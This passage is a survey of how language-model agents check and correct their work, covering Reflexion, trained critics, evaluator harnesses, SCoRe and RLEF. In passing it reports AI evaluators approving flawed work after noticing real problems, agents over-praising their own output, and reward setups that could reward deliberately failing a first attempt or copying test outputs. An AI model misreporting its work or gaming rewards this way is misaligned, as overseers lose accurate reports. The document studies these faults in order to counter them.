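Self-Refine improves a single output. An agent that takes dozens of actions must also work out which action caused a failure that appeared much later. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had the agent write a reflection after each failed attempt and start the task again with that reflection in its prompt.

1. The actor, a language model that may use ReAct's cycle of thoughts and actions, attempts the task with the stored lessons in its prompt. This produces a trajectory τ_t.
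2. The evaluator scores the attempt: r_t = M_e(τ_t). If it judges the attempt successful, the loop ends.
3. The self-reflection model writes a lesson from the attempt, the score and the earlier lessons: sr_t = M_sr(τ_t, r_t, mem).
4. The harness adds sr_t to the memory, mem, and returns to step 1. The memory usually holds only the last one to three lessons, so that the prompt still fits in the context window.

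In one task in the household game ALFWorld, an agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searched several drawers before it found a mug on desk 1, which also held a lamp. It picked up the mug, went to desk 2, which had no lamp, and wrote in a thought that it had found one there. It tried twice to use the lamp, got the message "Nothing happens" both times, and failed the task.

In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and planned to start there. On the second attempt, it went to desk 1, picked up the mug and turned on the lamp, completing the task in three commands.

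The reflection's diagnosis was doubtful, since the agent had already stood next to both objects and its search order had not caused the failure. It even took the mug first again on its second attempt. The reflection helped by recording the lamp's location, which was still correct because the restarted game had the same layout. A reflection can therefore help by preserving an observation even when it explains the failure poorly.

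### What judged each Reflexion attempt

Researchers often cite Reflexion as evidence for self-critique, but the agent's own opinion was not the only source of its verdicts.

| Task | Evaluator | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | The game signalled success. A handwritten rule stopped an attempt after more than 30 actions, or when the same action got the same reply more than three times. Another version used a language model in place of the rule. | 22 points |
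| HotPotQA | An exact comparison with the correct answer | 20 points |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | Up to six tests written by the model and run by a computer | 11 points |

In ALFWorld, the agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks over 12 rounds of learning. Extra attempts don't account for all of the improvement, because the comparison agent could also restart but stopped improving after six or seven trials. The reflections evidently helped, but they used the game's responses and its success signal.

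The HotPotQA agent received an oracle label marking each answer right or wrong, but not the correct answer itself. It tried again only after a wrong answer, so a revision could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In a version that supplied the relevant passages, written reflections added 8 points over putting only the latest attempt in the prompt. This supports the value of reflections, but only for an agent that receives a label showing when its answer is wrong.

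The programming experiments came closest to self-evaluation, and their results were mixed. GPT-4's score rose from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval but fell from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP, another set of short Python exercises. Shinn and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the model's own tests. Of the programs that passed those tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval, compared with 16.3% on MBPP. In each of these cases, the agent stopped and submitted the faulty program.

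This explains why the agent missed chances to improve on MBPP, but it doesn't fully explain why its score fell. An agent that stops too early submits its first program, as GPT-4 would have done without Reflexion. Unless the drop was due to chance, revisions must have broken some correct programs. This is plausible because, by the paper's figures, 59% of the programs that failed the model's tests on MBPP were correct. Shinn and colleagues considered such false alarms less harmful, because the agent might recognise that the test was wrong and leave the program alone.

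Reflexion also measured the effects of tests and written reflections separately, using 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% in a single attempt. With reflections but no tests, it solved 52%, because it could not tell when a program was already correct and kept editing it. With tests but no reflections, it stayed at 60%. With both, it reached 68%. Each change from 60% is only four problems, but the results suggest that reflections helped only when tests could indicate whether a program needed fixing.

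Reflexion had least success in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find a product that matches a request. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent was not improving and its reflections were unhelpful. Liu, Bai and colleagues later published a more favourable comparison in their survey, with success rates for ReAct and for one to three rounds of Reflexion:

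| Method | HotPotQA | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 28% | 40% | 35% |
| Reflexion, one round | 33% | 48% | 43% |
| Reflexion, two rounds | 40% | 52% | 46% |
| Reflexion, three rounds | 40% | 54% | 48% |

Most of the benefit came in the first two rounds. The 13-point gain on WebShop conflicts with the original result, and the survey took some of its figures from two other papers, so small differences between the rows should be given little weight. These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because current agents use far more capable models and seldom run Reflexion in its original form.

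### Self-review in the agents of 2026

Commercial coding agents still use parts of both methods, usually alongside tests. OpenAI's *Best practices* for Codex recommends having the agent write tests, run the relevant checks and review its changes for bugs before a person accepts them. Codex reviews every proposed code change at OpenAI. The guide also recommends a modest version of Reflexion's memory. When Codex makes the same mistake twice, it advises users to ask the agent for a retrospective and update AGENTS.md, a file of instructions that the agent loads in later sessions.

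Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code is more cautious about self-assessment. It warns that Claude stops when the work looks done, and that Claude has no other signal to go on unless it can run a check. It recommends a test, a build or a screenshot comparison, and describes several ways to keep the agent working until the check passes. In one, a script blocks the agent from finishing, although Claude Code overrides the script after eight consecutive blocks.

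Anthropic suggests using a subagent, a separate run of a model with its own context window, for a final review. The subagent sees the changed code and the criteria but not the reasoning behind the change. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* distinguishes this review from the checks an agent runs throughout a task, and explains that a fresh context keeps the assumptions of the code's author from influencing the verdict. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives examples of what such a review can catch, including code that fits the tests too closely and unusual inputs that the author missed.

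Anthropic warns that a model asked to look for gaps when reviewing work will usually report some even when the work is sound, and that fixing them all leads to needless code. It advises limiting the review to problems that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

Much self-checking now happens without a special prompt. The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1* reports that OpenAI still suggested telling the model to reflect extensively on the results of its earlier tool calls, at least when its built-in reasoning was off. But *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic tells developers to remove such instructions for Claude Opus 5, because the model checks its work better unprompted and they make it check too much. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes single requests that run for many minutes while the model gathers context, builds, and verifies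 its own work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* guide describes a maximum reasoning setting for tasks that need more exploration and verification.

The strongest current defence of self-critique is that a model's judgement depends on its prompt as well as its weights, so the same model can reach a different judgement when it reviews its work. A reviewer given the finished code, a list of requirements and the test results has different input from the author and a narrower task. Song and colleagues also give a reason to expect progress. They found that when models reasoned before scoring their answers, the generation-verification gap, measured relative to the room for improvement, grew with training compute.

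Practical results are consistent with this view. *SWE-Review and the Closed-Loop Imperative* (2026) describes a system in which a reviewer examines each proposed code change and sends it back for revision. This raised the share of issues resolved by up to 29.4 percentage points without any change to the coding model. The result is good evidence that reviewing a finished draft helps, but it supports self-critique only where the same model writes and reviews the code.

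## The view that a separate critic should judge the work

A model that reviews its own draft has the same weights and tendencies as when it wrote the draft, even with a fresh prompt. Some researchers therefore use a separate critic, which developers can train, instruct and test only for judging.

A coding agent has to plan, search, edit files and call tools correctly, and training all these abilities together may leave one of them weak. *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) argues that planning is the weak one, and that a critic can specialise in it while the agent carries out the actions. The critic can be much smaller than the agent, so it takes less computing power to train. It can also advise a commercial model whose weights are private. Developers can test the critic separately by giving it work with known faults and counting how many it finds. The agent also no longer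 has to grade work presented as its own, which can bias the verdict.

A critic can also work where no automatic check exists. For example, a model can look at a web page and give an opinion on whether it looks generic, which a program can't determine. Training a critic often requires known answers, but the trained critic can then give advice on tasks that have none.

A separate critic must also have something the agent lacks, such as different training, better instructions or a way to inspect the result. In experiments by Yen and colleagues, comments from a critic that lacked the grading criteria helped no more than starting over.

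### Outcome and process reward models

The simplest trained critics return a number. An outcome reward model estimates whether a complete attempt succeeded, while a process reward model scores each step.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, compared the two on competition mathematics. For the process model, people labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The model learned to estimate p_j, the probability that step j is correct, and scored a whole solution by multiplying these estimates:

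score = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_m

If three steps have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.40 of being correct, the solution scores their product, 0.37, and the low third value shows where the mistake probably is. An outcome model would give only one number for the whole solution.

The researchers had GPT-4 write many solutions to each problem and used a reward model to choose one. With the process model, this solved 78.2% of the test problems. On a set of recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the process model got 72.9% right and the outcome model 63.8%. Picking the most common answer got 61.3%. One reason for the difference is that the outcome model learned from final answers, so its training data marked solutions as correct even when they reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

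### Why a step may be neither right nor wrong

Judging whether an agent's action is correct is harder than checking whether a line of algebra follows from the one above it, because the agent often has to explore before it knows what the task requires.

In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) give two examples from web browsing. An agent that clicks the wrong button can press "back" and lose almost nothing, so calling the click an error overstates the harm. An agent tasked with posting a comment may have to leave the page to log in first, which looks like a step away from the goal but is necessary. Other actions, such as sending an email to the wrong person, are worse than a slip in algebra because the agent can't undo them.

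*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept step labels but added a category for exploration. Human experts labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 attempts. A step got +1 if it was correct and advanced the task, 0 if it was reasonable but had little effect, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. After an error, every step that depended on it also got −1 until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to something unrelated.

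Pairs of experts agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Three strong models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, matched the final labels on only 67% to 72%. Across the 20 models that Fan and colleagues tested, the most common faults were giving too many positive labels and confusing exploration with error. A critic that confuses exploration with error could stop an agent from gathering information it needs.

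Xi and colleagues replaced correctness with the chance of eventual success. Let r be the final reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The value of an action is

Q^π(s_t, a_t) = E[r | s_t, a_t, π]

This is the expected reward if the agent takes action a_t in state s_t and then continues with its usual policy π. Xi and colleagues call it the "promise" of the step. Its "progress" is the change since the previous step:

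Q^π(s_t, a_t) − Q^π(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

Suppose opening the login page raises an agent's chance of posting its comment from 30% to 70%. That step counts as progress of 0.4, even though the comment box is no longer on the screen. These probabilities depend on the agent's policy, π, so no single set of step scores is right for every agent. The same page can be promising for an agent that handles forms well but useless to one that doesn't.

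A process model trained on both quantities chose better actions than an outcome model. In the simulated shop WebShop, it raised a small agent's success rate from 57% to 76% when the harness kept eight candidate paths at each step. The method requires a harness that can follow several paths at once, which is impractical or impossible in many real environments. It also gives the agent only a score, with no explanation. A critic that writes advice avoids both problems, but written advice can be wrong in more ways than a score can.

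### CriticGPT and the cost of false alarms

OpenAI's CriticGPT, an early critic of this kind, was a version of GPT-4 trained to find faults in code written by ChatGPT. Its comments went to the people who rated ChatGPT's answers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one, so that the code had known faults. The programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write the kind the programmers preferred.

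On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But the model also reported bugs that weren't there. Longer critiques contained more real bugs and more false ones, and models that reported more false bugs also tended to find more real ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by changing how strongly a search procedure favoured long critiques, but they did not know which balance was best. Critiques contained fewer false bugs when people edited the model's comments than when the model worked alone.

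CriticGPT saw only short pieces of code. Its successor at OpenAI can read the whole repository and run the program. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that this access let a reviewer based on GPT-5 catch more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms. They deliberately accepted some missed bugs so that programmers would keep reading the comments. The value of a comment is

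P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose an unnoticed bug wastes 30 minutes, checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment that is 80% likely to be right saves 17 minutes on average, while one that is 20% likely to be right wastes 7, so the reviewer should leave the second one out.

At OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Trębacz and colleagues also found that the reviewer caught many known serious bugs with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, which fits the argument that checking work is often easier than producing it. But the same underlying model both wrote and reviewed the code, so these results are stronger evidence for training a model to review than for using a different model.

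An agent may handle a false alarm worse than a programmer, who can ignore a bad comment. The agent might act on it and break working code.

### Caddie: rewarding advice by what happens next

One way to discourage harmful advice is to train the critic on the results of its advice. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Caddie, which needs no step labels or examples of good critiques. The critic starts as Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, and learns by advising another copy of Qwen3-4B whose weights stay frozen.

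1. The agent works on a task until step k, which the harness picks at random from a fixed range. For factual questions the range is 1 to 10.
2. The critic reads the state s_k and writes G different critiques, f_1, …, f_G. Each has a short analysis of the attempt so far and advice for the next steps. The main experiments used G = 16.
3. The harness adds each critique to its own copy of s_k, and the agent continues from each copy until the task ends. It does this N times per critique, with N = 1 in the main experiments.
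4. Each critique receives the average final reward of its continuations: R_i = (1/N) Σ_n R(τ_{i,n}), where τ_{i,n} is the trajectory from the nth continuation.
5. The method compares each critique with the rest of its group: A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the G rewards.
6. Training makes the tokens in critiques with a positive A_i more likely and those in critiques with a negative A_i less likely. It changes only the critic's weights.

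Because every critique in a group starts from the same state, an easy task doesn't make mediocre advice look good. The last step also limits how far one update can go. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, the method maximises the average over all tokens of

min(ρA_i, clip(ρ, 0.80, 1.28) × A_i)

Here clip keeps ρ between 0.80 and 1.28. Once a helpful token has become 28% more likely, or an unhelpful one 20% less likely, moving its probability further in that direction brings no gain.

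In a small case with G = 4 and N = 1, an agent has to name the country where a film's director was born. It has already found the director's name but keeps searching for the film.

| Critique | Final answer | R_i | A_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the director's birthplace | Right | 1 | +1.73 |
| Search for the film's cast | Wrong | 0 | −0.58 |
| Answer with the country where the film was made | Wrong | 0 | −0.58 |
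| Look for a biography of the director | Wrong | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, which gives the values in the last column. The update makes the first critique more likely and the others less likely.

The fourth critique was sensible, but the agent happened to misread the biography. With N = 1, advice that leads to success 60% of the time still gets a reward of 0 in 40% of cases. More continuations reduce this noise, but N = 5 gave similar final results and took more computation. Over thousands of groups, good advice leads to success more often than failure. If all four continuations had succeeded, or all had failed, σ would be zero and the method would discard the group.

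After training, the agent decides when to ask the critic for advice, using a tool it can call up to three times per task. Fixed schedules sometimes worked better, but they were sensitive to timing. In one test on factual questions, moving a single critique from step 3 to step 4 raised the success rate from 17.8% to 30.9%.

### What the trained critic achieved

Polezhaev and colleagues trained separate critics for MuSiQue, whose questions require two to four linked facts, and for the household game ALFWorld. They compared these critics with the original Qwen3-4B and the much larger Kimi K3, both of which had instructions but no such training. The table shows success rates in percent.

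| Agent and task | No critic | Untrained Qwen3-4B critic | Untrained Kimi K3 critic | Trained 4B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue with 20 supplied passages | 21.6 | 23.3 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue with Wikipedia search | 10.4 | 16.1 | 19.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 23.8 | 20.2 | 30.2 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, MuSiQue with supplied passages | 46.6 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 55.9 |
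| Kimi K3, MuSiQue with supplied passages | 38.6 | 34.4 | 30.2 | 51.0 |

The last row is the strongest evidence for training the critic. A second copy of Kimi K3, given only instructions to act as a critic, lowered the agent's success rate by more than 8 points. A trained critic with 4 billion weights raised it by more than 12, although it had never advised Kimi K3 in training. Learning what advice leads to success evidently mattered more than the critic's general ability.

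Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, found the same pattern with a related method. On a tax-filing task, an untrained adviser lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%, and training the adviser raised it to 76.8%. Without further training, the same adviser raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6%. The test had only 25 tax profiles, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

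The MuSiQue gains may also partly reflect familiarity with the test. On its own, Kimi K3 scored lower than the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B, which suggests that something other than general ability affects the scores. An answer is marked correct only if it matches a reference answer almost word for word, so a critic trained on these results could learn to steer agents towards the expected wording.

Tests on other tasks suggest that this is not the whole explanation. The critics trained on MuSiQue raised Qwen3.8-27B's success on simulated customer service for a shop from 50.3% to between 58% and 59%. They showed no clear benefit on DeepDive, a set of difficult web-search questions. The critic trained with supplied passages lowered the same agent's success from 48.8% to 44.5%, though the drop could be chance, since there were only 64 questions and the standard errors were 1.6 and 3.2 points. The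 agent scored 49.8% with the critic trained using Wikipedia search.

The advice that helps most depends on the agent. On DeepDive, Qwen3-4B tended to stop before it had enough evidence and gained most when the critic suggested another search. Qwen3.8-27B tended to keep searching after it had found the answer and gained most from advice to stop and answer. A critic that learned from the small agent's mistakes may therefore give a larger agent the wrong advice.

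The same dependence appeared when the researchers trained the agent itself. Training Qwen3-4B directly on MuSiQue raised its score to 49.7%, slightly higher than the untrained agent scored with a critic. Adding the original critic to the trained agent gained only 2 more points, but a new critic, trained on the improved agent's attempts, raised the score to 63.6%.

Caddie's main practical limit is that every training example requires G × N continuations from the same state. Restoring that state is easy when the agent searches a fixed set of documents, but much harder when it has changed files, started programs or contacted outside services.

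### When the critic does the work

A critic trained on outcomes earns the maximum reward whenever it writes a complete correct solution and the agent copies it, so the training doesn't limit it to giving advice. Polezhaev and colleagues saw this in mathematics, where the critic increasingly supplied whole solutions after a few hundred training steps. They recommend Caddie for tasks where the agent still has to gather information.

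The boundary between judging the work and doing it isn't firm. In some DeepDive examples, the critic tells the agent exactly which paper title to give as its answer. In the customer-service tasks, it sometimes names the function to call and the values to enter. This can help the user, but the agent is then relying on the critic to solve part of the task.

Gandhi and colleagues measured this copying in coding agents. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. On its own, Qwen3-32B resolved 8.8% of them. With Claude Opus 4.6 as a critic that could give only general guidance, it resolved 26.8%, and when Opus could also suggest specific code, it resolved 40.6%. In a sample of 50 problems, the agent copied more than 30% of its final code from the detailed critiques in 23 cases, compared with one case under general guidance.

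The increase from 26.8% to 40.6% thus came largely from Opus writing the code. The increase from 8.8% to 26.8% is better evidence that criticism can help an agent do its own work.

The researchers then trained small critics to give only general guidance. The critics first learned to imitate Opus, and the researchers trained one further on pairs of better and worse critiques. The critics raised the resolution rates of six coding agents by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. An untrained 4-billion-weight critic lowered GPT-OSS-120B's resolution rate from 20.4% to 16.8%, while the trained version raised it to 34.8%.

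### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

Caddie and the coding critics learned from tasks with known results. In March 2026, Anthropic published an account of a critic for work with no answer key, including the appearance of web pages. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* quotes the account's author, Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs.

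Rajasekaran noticed that agents tended to praise their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. The solution was a separate evaluator with the same weights as the agent but different instructions and tools. For web design, the instructions replaced the question of whether a page was beautiful with four criteria: design coherence, originality, technical craft and usability. The evaluator was also given scored examples to set how strictly it graded. It opened each page in a browser, explored it and wrote a critique for the agent, which revised the page 5 to 15 times.

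Scores generally rose from round to round, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. Even the first versions were better than pages made without the criteria. The generator's prompt also included the criteria, so some of the improvement came from better instructions rather than criticism.

The harness used three agents to build complete applications. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a detailed product description, but left out most technical details because a mistake in them could spread to everything built afterwards. A generator then built one feature at a time, in stages called sprints.

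Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to test it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on a contract. The contract defined "finished" before the generator had written any code that it might otherwise defend. One contract, for a game's level editor, had 27 criteria.

After the sprint, the evaluator used Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, to click through the running application as a user would. It scored product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score fell below its minimum, the sprint failed, even if the other scores were high, and the generator received a list of faults.

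The first evaluator was poor. It found real problems, argued that they were minor and approved the work anyway. It also tested only the obvious features. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions, repeating this for several rounds before the grading was reasonable. The evaluator's strictness therefore came from a person's judgement, written into the prompt used for every sprint. Rajasekaran found it easier to make a separate evaluator strict than to make the generator critical of its own work.

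In the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 had to build a program for making simple video games. A single agent produced an application that looked plausible, but the characters didn't respond to the controls. The full harness, which cost more than 20 times as much, produced a game that Rajasekaran could play, although one wall was too high to jump over.

The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator, because the harness also had a planner, used far more computation and attempted a more ambitious product. The evidence is one engineer's account of a few builds, and the same engineer wrote the criteria, tuned the evaluator and judged the results.

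After Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Rajasekaran removed the sprints and moved the evaluation to the end of the build. The generator could now do many tasks by itself that had previously needed the evaluator, and checking them was wasted effort. The evaluator still helped on harder work. In a music application that took about four hours and $124 to build, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record. It couldn't judge how the music sounded, because Claude can't hear.

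Anthropic has released stronger models since then, so the range of tasks that need such an evaluator has probably shrunk again. Rajasekaran recommends retesting each part of a harness with each new model.

### When a critic repays its cost

A critic can help on tasks the agent would have failed and do damage on tasks it would have completed. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the balance as a formula. Let p be the agent's failure rate without the critic. The correction rate c is the share of those failures that become successes with the critic, and the corruption rate γ is the share of successes that become failures. The change in the success rate is

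Δ = p × c − (1 − p) × γ

Suppose an agent fails on a fraction p of tasks, and a critic's feedback fixes a fraction c of those failures but spoils a fraction γ of the successes. The critic improves results only if p > γ / (c + γ). If the agent rarely fails, there are few failures to fix and many successes that the feedback could spoil.

Vasudev and colleagues tested this with a critic that ranked steps from failing attempts as riskier than steps from successful ones about 94% of the time. When the critic predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA, this lowered the success rate of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38.5% at best. The warnings disrupted attempts that would have succeeded and rarely rescued the others.

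On ALFWorld, an agent based on Qwen3-8B failed about 89% of the time in a trial on 50 tasks. The researchers estimated c at 12% and γ at 56%, which puts the threshold at 82%. The formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points, and the best method gained a statistically significant 2.8 points on the full set of 202 tasks. The researchers recommend running a trial of this size before deploying a critic. But when the agent rarely succeeds, a small trial can give only a rough value for γ, because there are few successes to disrupt.

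Their critic only gave a warning, so it is close to a worst case. Specific guidance should raise c, and Caddie's training penalises advice that causes failures. Even so, a critic that spots errors accurately isn't necessarily useful, so developers have to measure what the agent does after receiving its comments.

The critic's benefit must also justify its cost. If a completed task is worth V, and the critic raises the success rate by Δ and the average cost of an attempt by K, the critic pays for itself when V × Δ > K. For Qwen3-32B, general guidance from Opus 4.6 raised the success rate by 18 percentage points and the cost per problem from $0.05 to $0.28. That is about $1.28 for each additional problem resolved, which is cheap if the alternative is an hour of a programmer's time. A small trained critic can save money. It raised the share of problems Qwen3-Next-80B resolved from 20.0% to 25.2%,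 and lowered the average cost from $0.08 to $0.03 because the agent needed fewer steps.

A critic is therefore most likely to be worth using when the agent often fails, the critic has been shown to help that particular agent, and mistakes are serious enough to justify the extra computation. The money spent on a critic could also go toward a stronger agent. Gandhi and colleagues did not test Opus 4.6 working alone, so their results don't show whether using it as a critic works better than giving it the task directly.

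## The view that correction should be trained into the agent

Caddie trained a critic and left the agent's weights unchanged. The alternative is to train the agent to correct its own work without a second model. A prompt can only draw on abilities the model already has. If a model has never learned to find and fix mistakes, asking it to review its answer may produce text that reads like a review but fixes nothing. Ordinary text contains few examples of correction because people usually publish finished work. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *ReasoningFlow* that verification rarely appears in well-organised news or argumentative writing.

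Training on outcomes can develop the ability without such examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If checking a draft leads to higher scores, the model learns to check more often. GRPO, a common version, compares several attempts at the same task, much as Caddie compares critiques written from the same state.

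### SCoRe: rewarding real corrections

The first strong result came from Google DeepMind's *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024). The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Flash competition mathematics problems, then asked it to fix any error in its answer without saying whether there was one. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4% because the model changed correct answers to incorrect ones far more often than it fixed errors.

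An obvious remedy is to collect good corrections and train the model to imitate them. The SCoRe paper tested two versions of this: STaR, which trains on the model's own successful revisions, and Pair-SFT, which trains on wrong answers paired with separately written right answers to the same problems. The table compares both with SCoRe, the paper's own method. All figures are percentages of the full set of problems.

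| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, with examples of right answers kept | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Imitation failed for two reasons. Models often learned to make no real change, most clearly in the fourth row, where no answer went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. They also learned to correct the original model's wrong answers, but training changed the mistakes they made. As Pair-SFT training continued, the model became better at correcting the original model's answers and worse at correcting its own.

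Reinforcement learning solves the second problem, because the model practises on its current mistakes, but it doesn't automatically solve the first. A model can earn the same reward by improving its answer between attempts or by giving its best answer immediately and repeating it. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model soon learned to repeat its first answer.

SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first rewards only the second answer and strongly penalises any change in the probabilities of the first. Since the first answers stay about as flawed as before, the model can raise its reward only by revising them. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

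bonus = α × (r_2 − r_1)

Here r_1 and r_2 are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. The bonus is α for turning a wrong answer into a right one, −α for turning a right answer into a wrong one, and 0 if correctness doesn't change.

Under this formula, two right answers earn 2 in total, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α. When α is above 1, a model could increase its reward by deliberately failing its first attempt. The results show no sign of this, since first answers were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus. Removing the bonus reduced the improvement between attempts from 4.4 points to 2.6, and skipping the first stage reduced it to 2.2.

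Before training, the model's score fell by 11.2 points from the first attempt to the second. After training, it rose by 4.4 points, which gives the paper's headline gain of 15.6 points. Most of that gain came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The corruption rate γ fell from about 30% to 2%, while the correction rate c rose only from about 10% to 14.5%. The model's ability to fix wrong answers improved more in programming. On the Python exercises in HumanEval, it fixed 15.2% of all the problems on the second attempt, compared with 7.9% before training, and its score rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second.

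A model trained to answer only once got 61.8% of the mathematics problems right, and SCoRe's second answers scored just 2.6 points higher. Revision appeared more useful when combined with majority voting. With 32 answers per problem, voting raised accuracy by 7.4 points when all the answers were independent and by 10.5 points when half were corrections. SCoRe trained only one round of revision, and Google has since replaced the models tested.

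### RLEF: learning to use test results

SCoRe gives the model no outside feedback when it revises. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models to revise programs using test results. The tasks came from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems.

The loop is like Self-Debug's, with public tests and up to three attempts. A separate set of private tests then helps determine the reward, which is 1 if the final program passes every test and −1 if it fails any. A response with no valid code gets a penalty of 0.2. The private tests also discourage reward hacking, because a model that copies the expected outputs from the feedback will fail them.

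The next table shows the percentage of problems solved when each model could write up to three programs and submit one.

| Model | Three independent programs | Up to three attempts with test results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after RLEF | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B after RLEF | 30.3 | 40.1 |

Before training, seeing test results helped the models little more than another independent try, and they often resubmitted the same program after an error message. After training, the larger model scored almost 10 points higher with feedback than without it. Its repairs became much less reliable when the researchers substituted test results from an unrelated problem, so the content of the feedback mattered. Imitation again did poorly, as training the larger model on its own successful conversations left its score at about 27%.

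RLEF's advantage shrank when the models could write many more programs. With 100 programs and ten submissions per problem, it raised the larger model's score from 50.3% to 54.5%. Much of its benefit therefore came from solving problems in fewer attempts.

Later systems use the same approach as RLEF, including Goedel-Prover-V2, which was trained to correct proofs using Lean's error messages. Models still differ widely in how well they use feedback, as Yen and colleagues found with Python exercises. Differences in training could explain this, but those experiments didn't test the cause.

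### Reasoning models that check themselves

SCoRe and RLEF divide the work into separate attempts. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, can revise their work within a single response. They write a long passage of reasoning before the final answer, and developers use reinforcement learning to reward answers that a program can verify. Developers don't reward checking directly, but the reasoning often includes it. A model may substitute a result back into an equation, find a contradiction and return to an earlier step.

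Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, looked for the mechanism behind self-verification in a model trained with DeepSeek-R1's recipe on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. Disabling as few as three attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between positions in the text, could stop the model from verifying its answers. The researchers found similar components in the model before this training, so reinforcement learning may strengthen and organise an ability that is already partly present rather than create a new one.

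*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) also supports this view. A reasoning model's internal activations contain information about whether its answer is correct, and this information is weaker in models without reasoning training. But the paper concludes that the models don't use it efficiently, so they may keep working after reaching a right answer.

### Do the checks change answers?

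Researchers disagreed in 2025 about whether this checking corrects mistakes or mostly repeats what the model has already concluded. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They located where each model first reached a candidate answer and tracked whether that answer later changed.

Over 90% of the checks made after the first candidate answer confirmed the existing answer. For most models, fewer than 2% of these checks replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The text after the first candidate answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

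Kang and colleagues then compared two models before and after reinforcement learning to see what training had improved. The accuracy of first answers rose by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, while the benefit of later checks grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Adding more examples of successful corrections to imitation training didn't make models better at correcting themselves either.

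The checks are more useful than the 90% figure suggests. When the first answer is right, a check can at best confirm it. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer reduced its token use by 30% but lowered its accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. Continuing to reason therefore corrected roughly a fifth of the problems it would otherwise have got wrong. Whether that justifies the extra computation depends on how serious a mistake would be.

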